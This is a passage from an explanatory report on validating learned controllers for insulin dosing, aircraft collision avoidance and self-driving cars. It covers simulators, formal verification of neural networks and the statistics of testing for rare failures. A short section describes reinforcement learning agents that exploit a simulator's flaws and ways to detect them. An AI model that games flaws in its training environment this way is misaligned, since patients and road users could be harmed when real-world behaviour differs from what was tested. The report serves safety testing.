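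*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that early versions of the UVA/Padova simulator produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at any time of day, while the 2017 version lets insulin sensitivity change over the day. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* used a different simulator because UVA/Padova does not model physical activity. An agent trained only in UVA/Padova therefore cannot learn there how to respond to exercise, which can lower glucose quickly.

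### Controllers that learned in simulation

In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator for testing controllers that engineers had designed. Reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a simulator's mistakes, so a learned strategy can depend on a fault that would rarely affect a designed controller. The FDA's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is suitable for training.

Papers on learned controllers often blur the difference between the UVA/Padova simulator, which the FDA accepted, and other implementations of it. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested its controller on 20 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source Python implementation, and cites the FDA's approval of UVA/Padova as a reason to trust the results. But the FDA accepted the original program, with 300 virtual patients, for a stated use. Simglucose is a separate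 implementation with 30 patients, so that acceptance carries over only if someone shows that the two programs behave alike.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* divided 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, six for choosing between agents and six for the final test. This split guards against an agent that memorises its patients, which was the problem when Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient. It can't reveal an error in the equations, because all 30 patients share them.

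Very few learned controllers have been tried in people. The closest case is a University of Virginia trial that adds a component trained by reinforcement learning to an existing automatic insulin system. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming Added to Existing Control* describes a randomised crossover, in which participants use the system both with and without the new component. Syfrah, another clinical trial listing site, gives the main measure as time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL during 18-hour hotel stays, and the planned end date as July 2025. Neither listing includes results, so they don't show how well the component works.

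Another system, RL-DITR, learned to dose insulin for type 2 diabetes by interacting with a patient model other than UVA/Padova. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 16 patients used it and their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), with no severe hypoglycaemia. The study had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital when anyone adjusts the insulin. Sixteen patients are also too few to reveal a rare harm.

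Neural networks have also done well in people when used to reproduce an existing controller. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot crossover in which a neural network kept patients' glucose in range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for an established controller, and below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time, against 1.8%, with a sixth of the computation. In a later trial with six adults, covered by *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of those the original algorithm would have given. Much of the evidence for a clinically tested controller can also support a network that reproduces it this closely, but an agent that developed its own strategy in a simulator has no comparable evidence behind it.

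### Checking a simulator against the world

The most direct check is to run the same situation in simulation and in reality. Suppose testers run 100 approaches to a school bus in simulation, then repeat them on a test track with the same software, speeds and layout, and the car fails five times in each. If the five track failures all came from approaches that the car had passed in simulation, the simulator predicted none of them, even though the failure rates match. Testers therefore have to report how often the results agreed run by run, as well as the two totals. They should also repeat some track runs to measure how much disagreement is normal, since two runs on the same track also differ.

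Waymo could do a version of this on a very large scale, because its cars have driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles. Its engineers could regenerate recorded drives with the world model and compare what the driving software detects and does when given the real and the generated sensor data. Waymo calls the model's output "hyper-realistic", but its announcement includes no such comparison and no other measure of realism. Outsiders can judge the output from videos, but a video that looks real to a person can still mislead a perception network. The diabetes researchers have documented their simulator's errors much better than Waymo has documented its world model's.

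The comparison also has to cover the agent's results, since most of the controllers from Singh's more accurate simulators failed elsewhere.

A simulator can match real averages and still leave out dangerous cases such as hypoglycaemia, so testers have to compare whole distributions, especially at the dangerous end. For glucose, this includes the number, depth and length of low episodes, and for driving, the shortest gaps between vehicles and the hardest braking. A simulator can reproduce typical traffic very well and still contain no driver who brakes late.

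Real data used to build a simulator can't also serve as an independent check of it. After the first comparison, Visentin fitted the 2013 model to 47 patients over about 20 hours each, letting meal absorption and insulin sensitivity vary between meals, and the fit was good. But a model with dozens of adjustable parameters can fit many different curves. Because those patients came in for three separate sessions, the model could have been tested harder by fitting it to one session and predicting the next. The equivalent test for a world model would use a city whose recordings weren't used to build either the model or the agent.

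Testers need to count scenes with rare conditions separately. Four kinds of weather, three of lighting, three road types and four positions for a bus make 144 combinations, and a set of 100,000 ordinary scenes may contain no examples of some of them. Simulation fills such gaps cheaply. The Adver-City dataset, for example, uses CARLA to recreate dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. The accident reports make the situations realistic, but the realism of the fog still depends on CARLA. Testers need at least a few real examples of a rare condition to tell whether the simulated version is useful.

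### Catching an agent that exploits the simulator

One way to catch an agent that has learned a simulator's quirks is to test it in a second simulator that another team built separately. For insulin, a simple first step is to train the agent in the version without daily variation and test it in the 2017 version, which has it. If performance drops sharply, the agent was probably relying on breakfast and dinner behaving identically. The two versions share most of their equations, however, so a good score on both is weaker evidence than a bad score on one, since the agent may be relying on quirks they share.

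Testers can also vary the suspected quirk itself. In the school bus example, where every stop arm folded after twenty seconds, they would make the arm stay out for anywhere from five seconds to ten minutes and check whether the car still waited. Developers can also vary such details during training, a technique called domain randomisation. Liu and David describe its use for both the look of a scene and its physics. They also describe a stronger, related technique, in which a second program learns to disturb the agent while it trains.

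Randomisation can vary only what the simulator represents. The 2008 diabetes simulator had 100 virtual adults who differed in every parameter, but all of them lacked the mechanism that makes insulin act more strongly at low glucose. Adding more virtual adults would not have revealed the omission. Human trials did, and researchers then had to write a new equation. Varying the parameters can cover uncertainty about their values, but finding a missing process usually requires data from real patients or roads.

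### Credibility for a stated purpose

Standards for simulator credibility start from the decision the simulator will inform, because a simulator can be realistic enough for one decision but not for another. For medical devices, the usual standard is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. The developer first states the question and the model's "context of use", which is its exact role in answering that question. The developer then judges the risk of using the model, based on how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence and how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence must be that the code is correct, that the predictions match real measurements, and that those measurements resemble the intended use.

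The 2013 simulator provides reasonable support for trying an insulin controller on twenty volunteers in a clinic, but very poor support for selling it for unsupervised use at home. In the clinic, the simulator may be nearly the only evidence, but nurses check the volunteers' glucose and sugar is within reach, so a mistake would probably cause a brief spell of low glucose that somebody treats at once. At home, the same mistake could kill a sleeping patient, and the 96 traces after two supervised meals barely resemble months of ordinary life. The FDA made roughly this distinction in 2008, a decade before V&V 40.

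For driving, United Nations guidelines on assessing automated vehicles, called the New Assessment/Test Method, take a similar approach to the whole chain of simulation software. They look at five properties:

- capability, or what the simulation can represent and with what risks
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces real data
- correctness, or whether its code and inputs are sound
- usability, which includes the training of the people who run it
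- fitness for purpose, or whether it suits the vehicle's operating domain and the test in question

Waymo's world model, for instance, is remarkably capable but has no published accuracy figures. An engineer could reasonably use it to find scenes in which the car behaves badly, because a person can check whether each failure scene is plausible. Using it to claim a low crash rate would require far better evidence of its accuracy, because nobody reviews millions of successes. Deciding how much weight to give simulated successes relative to real miles is a statistical problem, and solving it requires a measurement of the gap between simulation and reality.

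### Requirements for the data itself

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, extends these demands to training and test datasets. The data should be accurate, complete and representative of the operating domain, and the test data should be independent of the training data. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that the standard gives high-level guidance, and that researchers have done too little to turn such properties into measurable requirements backed by evidence. They propose tracing each safety requirement to a figure that someone can check in the data.

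For the school bus, the chain might begin with the requirement that the car detects a signalling bus at 80 metres. That leads to a requirement on the data, such as 2,000 different buses with the stop arm out, at least 300 of them at dusk and 300 partly hidden by other vehicles. Further requirements might cap labelling errors at 1% and keep any single bus from appearing in both the training and the test data. These numbers are illustrations. Choosing them well is hard because nobody knows in advance how many dusk scenes a network needs. Synthetic scenes can supply missing examples, but if all 300 dusk buses come from one generator, the dataset meets the requirement while covering only the kinds of dusk scene that generator produces.

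Datasets also change after release. Developers commonly run what Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel, in which they find mistakes made in use, correct the labels, retrain and redeploy. At Waymo, a critic model flags poor driving from more than 100 million autonomous miles, and the flagged cases go into a simulator for reinforcement learning. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but once the car has trained on a case, passing it again shows only that the training worked. Testers therefore need a continuing supply of new real cases that they keep out of training.

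## Proving properties of a trained network

No matter how many new cases testers collect, an agent can still fail on an input nobody tried. For some neural networks, a mathematical proof can show that every input in a given region produces an output from a specified set of allowed outputs. Each proof applies to one trained network.

A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that produces a forbidden output. It may find one, show that none can exist, or run out of time. A proof covers every input in the region, including untested ones, but none outside it.

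### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by fixed numbers learned in training, add the results and apply a simple function. In most verification research that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a toy network reads a car's distance x from the lane centre in metres, negative to the left, and outputs the size of the steering correction in degrees:

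- A = ReLU(x)
- B = ReLU(−x)
- output = A + B

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 while x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method calculates the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows A and B to both be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

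Better versions of bound propagation, such as the widely used CROWN family of methods, write each bound as a linear function of x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and B is at most (1 − x)/2. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, which proves the property.

In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up, so the verifier may have to split the region. In this example, splitting at zero makes even the crude method work. When x is between −1 and 0, A is zero and the output is at most 1, and the other half works the same way.

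Exact search instead splits the problem into cases by whether each ReLU is on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can check. The output is x when only A is on and −x when only B is on, and both are at most 1. The other two combinations are possible only at x = 0, where the output is 0.

Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. The general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, verifiers use bounds to show that most units can't change state within the input region being checked, and consider both states only for the rest.

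### Advice for avoiding other aircraft

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next situations with known probabilities, and computed the best advice for each situation. The resulting table took up more than two gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Their training data was therefore synthetic and did not come from real flights.

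Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The system picks one of the 45 networks according to the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

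Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them by exact search. Five of them illustrate the range of results:

| Situation and required output | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 of 45, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
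| Same: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Counterexamples for 35 of 36 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | |

The counterexample in the fourth row revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table it had learned from, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the third row came from the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice. The team decided that this was acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks.

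The proof in the first row gives limited reassurance because it covers only aircraft that are less than a second apart. They are 1,500 to 1,800 feet from each other, with one flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more, so they close at 1,940 feet per second or more. A turn of three degrees per second would come far too late. The property is true and worth having, but safety depends on whether earlier advice keeps the aircraft out of that position.

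### Proofs about a whole encounter

A proof that collision-avoidance networks keep aircraft safe has to include how the aircraft move and how the advice changes along the way. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from every near-collision, meaning two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and with no vertical separation. They then worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier positions could have led there, given the networks' advice. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid so that they could run the networks on every grid point.

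The assumptions favoured the system. The other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft with the system followed its advice instantly. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, also caused collisions from the same starting positions. In one case, a faster aircraft was coming from behind, and the slower one was already moving out of its path when the networks' advice turned it back into that path.

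By narrowing the operating domain to aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved that no collision could occur, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs, so an aircraft would have to use the same rounding for the proof to cover it. They also checked for collisions only once per second of flight.

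They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulated encounters. Each batch contained 17 collisions on average when the aircraft were at the same height, but only 0.07 when the aircraft were still closing the vertical gap. The second figure amounts to seven collisions in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. A developer who ran a single batch would probably have missed this second kind of collision.

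The proof for fast aircraft depends on every assumption of the encounter model. If the other aircraft turns, or a pilot takes five seconds to react, the proof no longer applies. Like a simulator, the model must be compared with real data to check whether it resembles real encounters. The table that the networks learned from could also be wrong. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that earlier research had shown the original proposal for ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, to be unsafe. A network that copied an unsafe table perfectly would pass every check against that table.

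### Current speed and size

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 competing tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The 2017 program took an average of 2.7 hours per network for the 41 proofs about the score threshold. In 2026 a French tool, PyRAT, answered each of the first 45 ACAS Xu questions in less than three seconds, not counting start-up. Graphics processors account for some of the difference.

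It is hard to give a size limit for networks whose properties can be proved, because the number of inputs that vary, and how far they vary, can matter more than the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a network).

| Network | Parameters | What varies | Answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
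| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, by various amounts | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The tool α,β-CROWN proved every property tested on VGG16, although VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the transformers. The transformers are harder to verify because they multiply varying quantities by each other, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but the organisers of that test had removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples, so the test can't expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, so the table uses the result from α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. No tool proved any property in the traffic-sign test.

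Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers, or missing or invalid counterexamples, for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its makers built it in two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding agent. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may therefore fail in practice. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer who relies on a proof should at least run a second, independently written verifier.

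### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input, but a driving network may take thousands of pixel values. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. They worked only in the CARLA simulator, on a highway and an arterial road, with a car driving at a constant 20 mph. For each road they trained one network in clear conditions only, and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

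At each sampled position on the route, they rendered a clear image and, say, a foggy one from exactly the same spot, and blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The smallest images contain 7,056 pixel values, but only one number, s, varies, so the method can handle 100,000 units. The team cut the range of s into 16 pieces, bounded the steering on each piece and kept the worst result.

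The researchers derived the allowed steering error from the width of the lane. A Tesla Model 3 in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. At speed v, with a distance L between the axles, a constant steering error δ (in radians) moves the car sideways by v²T²δ/(2L) after T seconds. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, an error of about 0.84 degrees moves the car 0.668 metres. The researchers chose T based on when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, then used the same value for the arterial road.

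A successful proof shows that the change in steering caused by the fog, averaged over all sampled positions on the route, stays within 0.84 degrees for every combination of fog strengths. The arterial road has 133 positions, so even ten strengths at each would make 10¹³³ combinations. Each proof attempt took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The team compared 12 proof attempts with simulated laps, leaving out the clear condition, where there is nothing to prove. In ten cases, the car stayed in its lane when the proof succeeded and left it when the proof failed. The other two were on the arterial road, where the network trained in all conditions drove well in fog and at night but no proof was possible. The proof must hold even if the fog varies from one position to the next, while each lap had the same fog throughout, so a car can stay in its lane on every lap and still fail the proof's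 stricter requirement.

Averaging over the route is the weakest part of the method because it can hide a large steering error. Positions on the arterial road are 1.6 seconds apart. If the steering were wrong by ten times the tolerance at one position and stayed that way until the next, an uncorrected car would end up about five metres to the side, but the route average would rise by less than a tenth of the tolerance. The team tried judging each network by its worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly. An average over a few seconds might be a better compromise.

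The results on the arterial road suggest that this is a real problem. The network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. At full strength, its average steering change was only 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun. It exceeded the tolerance only at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 in fog and 1.87 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the proof attempt found a failure hidden between the test cases. But the laps were at full strength, where the average was acceptable, so intermediate strengths cannot explain why the car left its lane. The method correctly rejected the network, but apparently for the wrong reason. For the other network in low sun, the proof succeeded even though the car drifted by as much as 2.19 feet, the entire allowance.

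The method also measures changes from the network's own steering in clear conditions, so it doesn't count errors already present in that steering. A half-and-half blend may not match what CARLA would render as half-strength fog. The team had earlier dropped a mathematical fog model that looked fairly realistic, because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to CARLA's own fog. The blends could have a similar fault. Laps at intermediate fog strengths would show whether they do.

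### Regions that are hard to describe

Proofs are easiest when the inputs are measurements. For an insulin agent that reads a few numbers, one property to prove could be "if glucose is below 80 mg/dL and falling, the dose is zero". If the agent's network is about the size of an ACAS Xu network, current tools could probably check this in seconds. As with the aircraft, though, this would not prove that the patient's glucose stays above 70 mg/dL, because that also depends on earlier doses and on how the body responds over several hours. A proof about the whole process would need a model of the patient, and errors in that model could make the conclusion wrong for the real patient.

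The input region for a proof about a camera network is hard to specify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and their relations in space and time, while a camera network receives pixels. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a signalling school bus. Most proofs about camera networks therefore take one photograph and let each pixel change slightly, which covers sensor noise but not a bus seen from another angle.

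Another option is to attach an image generator to the front of the network, so that the region consists of every image the generator can produce. One set of questions in the 2026 competition used a generator that draws a vehicle ahead, given its distance and four other numbers. The verifier had to prove or disprove that a second network would estimate roughly the right distance from the image. For the 21 questions, the best tools found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce.

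Clinical text is harder still, because there is no natural way to change a word slightly. The competition included small classifiers with 128 hidden units, some trained on medical text, that could screen messages before a chatbot answers them. A separate language model first turned each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers did this for a sentence and several rewordings, then drew the smallest box containing all the results. The verification tools had to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. The best tools did so for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may be points that no sentence produces, and a patient's own wording may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

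Zheng and colleagues describe severe problems of scale and specification in proving properties of the large language models that drive most medical agents. They recommend proving properties of the smaller parts around such a model, such as the program that checks its proposed actions and the simple controller that takes over when a check fails.

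## How much testing rare failures require

Nobody can yet prove much about the behavior of the large neural networks that control medical agents or interpret a car's camera images, so developers have to run them many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, developers have to work out how much evidence of reliability a long run of successes provides.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need enough trials that an agent with a rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

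(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND Corporation, applied this to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. Driving that far would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 mph.

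In medicine, showing that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 cases with no serious error. If a doctor needs ten minutes to judge each case, judging them all takes 5,000 hours. The 100 consultations in the NOHARM benchmark could show, at best, that a system's severe error rate is below 3%.

An agent that only just meets the requirement will nearly always fail this test. If an agent's true failure rate is half the limit, testers should expect 1.5 failures in 3/p trials and have only a 22% chance of seeing none. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Testers can continue after a failure, but they then need about 4.7/p trials in total, or 6.3/p after two failures. A medical agent that made one serious error would need about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

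More precise claims need far more evidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if self-driving cars had a death rate like that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it.

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. An agent that misreads a patient's kidney function may repeat the mistake at every dose, so 30,000 decisions about 300 patients provide much less evidence than one decision about each of 30,000 patients.

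### What a software update does to the count

Strictly, an update resets the count to zero, because the formula assumes every trial tests the same agent. Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles between its last two safety reports, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The reports are three months apart, so the fleet covers nearly four million miles a week. A release on the road for six weeks would collect about 24 million miles. If nobody died, the bound would be 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate.

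Starting again from zero after each update is stricter than necessary, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. A developer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and have people review the cases where they act differently. But this covers only the recorded situations. The release behind Waymo's school bus fault changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and few people would have thought to check school buses before it.

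### Why simulated runs alone are not enough

Simulated trials are cheap, so a developer might hope to reach 3/p in a simulator. The difficulty is that an agent can pass in simulation and fail in the same situation in reality. Call the share of situations where this happens d. The real failure rate is then at most the simulated failure rate plus d, and after N simulated runs without a failure the developer can say only that

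real failure rate ≤ 3/N + d

No number of simulated runs brings the bound below d. If d is 1 in 10,000, a million runs give a bound of 1.03 in 10,000, and a billion runs give one still just above 1 in 10,000.

Testers can measure d by repeating simulated situations in the real world, but the same formula applies to that measurement. Showing that d is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 real runs in which the agent never fails where the simulator predicted success. If the agent had no failures at all in those runs, they would be enough to show that its failure rate is below one in 10,000 without the simulator.

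More simulation would help if someone could show that the simulator is wrong by at most some factor, for example that real failures are at most ten times as common as simulated ones. Testers can check this for common failures, as Visentin did for hypoglycaemia in the diabetes simulator. They can't check it for failures that happen once in 10,000 cases, because they don't have the real failures to compare against.

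### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most real driving is uneventful, so most test miles provide very little information. Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for this in the result. As *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) sets out, each failure gets a weight equal to the probability of its situation in real use, f(x), divided by its probability in the test, g(x):

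estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all failures

Suppose a child steps out from behind a bus in one of every 100,000 drives, and testers stage this with a dummy in half of their 10,000 drives. Each collision then has a weight of 1/100,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/50,000. If the car hits the dummy 20 times, the estimated rate is 20/50,000 divided by 10,000, or four collisions in 100 million drives. At that rate, ordinary driving would produce one such collision every 25 million drives on average.

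The same idea can reduce the testing a medical agent needs. Suppose a dosing agent makes serious errors only in patients with severe kidney disease, who are 1% of its patients. An overall error rate of one in 10,000 is then a rate of one in 100 within that group, so 300 failure-free cases from the group are enough, instead of 30,000 from all patients. But someone has to justify the assumption that the agent makes no serious errors in the other 99%.

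In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) tried the method on a simulated highway, with traffic modelled on recorded driving in Michigan. At each moment, their software scored every manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle might make by multiplying how often drivers really make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. When a vehicle had a high enough score, the software made that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely and left the other vehicles alone. This changed only about 1.5% of the manoeuvres near the car under test.

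The team's car, trained by reinforcement learning, crashed in 4.6% of the 400-metre tests in this traffic. After weighting, its rates for all five types of crash matched those from ordinary simulated traffic, within the precision of the test. The team needed 23,200 tests to reach a precision that would have taken 141 million in ordinary simulated traffic. That is a reduction by a factor of about 6,000, compared with about 500 for a second, more cautious car.

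The savings apply only to the simulated highway. The traffic model came from daytime driving on dry roads, so the tests could not reveal whether a car would lose its lane in rain. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) later trained a neural network to choose the dangerous manoeuvres and also tested a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. In a simulated highway test, the method needed about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million. They call the estimates unbiased, meaning that they match the results from ordinary simulated traffic on average. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimates will be wrong, and running more tests will not correct them.

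Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of runs without reducing d. It is most useful when the weighted tests are real, such as the staged bus encounters, because then the main thing left to estimate is how often the situation arises. An error in that frequency causes a proportional error in the estimated collision rate, so if children step out ten times as often as the testers assumed, the true rate is ten times the estimate.

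### Pairing real tests with simulated ones

The other legitimate gain comes from running the same situations in simulation and in reality. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated drives a car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 10 metres. Testers also drive the real car in 100 of those situations, and it gets half a metre closer on average than its simulated copy did. The best estimate for the real car is then about 9.5 metres. This difference between simulated and real results, the sim-to-real gap, usually varies much less than the distance itself, so a few paired runs can measure it well.

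Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, turn this into an estimator with a known precision. With n paired runs, k further simulated runs and a correlation r between the real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − r² × k/(k + n)) × (variance of one real result) / n

Without the simulator, the first factor would be 1. When k is much larger than n, the factor approaches 1 − r², and so does the share of real tests that the developer still needs. That share is 19% for a correlation of 0.9 and 75% for a correlation of 0.5.

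One driving experiment combined 138 real passages through intersections with a simulated reconstruction of each and 781 more simulated passages. The real and simulated measurements of the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. With the simulations, the 138 real tests estimated the average closest distance as precisely as 807 real tests alone would have. More simulated runs would have made the estimate more precise, since a correlation that high could in principle remove 99% of the variance.

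The method worked much less well on a four-legged robot. Over 200 paired runs, the correlation between the robot's real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07, so the simulator added almost nothing. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They equate the gain with 38% more real tests, but the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to adding about 13 runs to the 200. Excluding the 50 training pairs from the estimate cancelled most of the benefit.

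The method needs care with rare failures. Luo and colleagues estimate averages and leave the worst cases to future work. When each run is recorded only as "failed" or "did not fail", and real and simulated failures are equally common and rare, the correlation r is roughly the share of real failures that also occur in the simulator, so an r of 0.9 would mean nine in ten. With 138 pairs and a failure rate of one in 10,000, there would almost certainly be no failures, so nobody could estimate r. Developers can instead pair measurements that exist in every run, such as the closest distance or the hardest braking, but then they have to show that those measurements predict the rare failure.

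Luo and colleagues point out that test records from an earlier version of the agent can serve as the second source of data instead of a simulator, so a developer could reuse some of the old evidence after an update.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive enough miles before release, and no company has done so. Waymo has collected its miles after release, with paying passengers, and reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nine million in Atlanta.

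| Outcome of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Approximate crashes expected from human drivers | Approximate Waymo crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |

The human figures come from police crash reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by the miles all vehicles drive would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe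 as they are.

Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such adjustment.

The gains differ greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from all driverless operators, most of them from Waymo, and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes the automated car was hit about eight times as often as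 it hit another vehicle. The automated cars are still partly responsible for some of those crashes if they brake more abruptly than the drivers behind them expect.

### Independent analyses and objections

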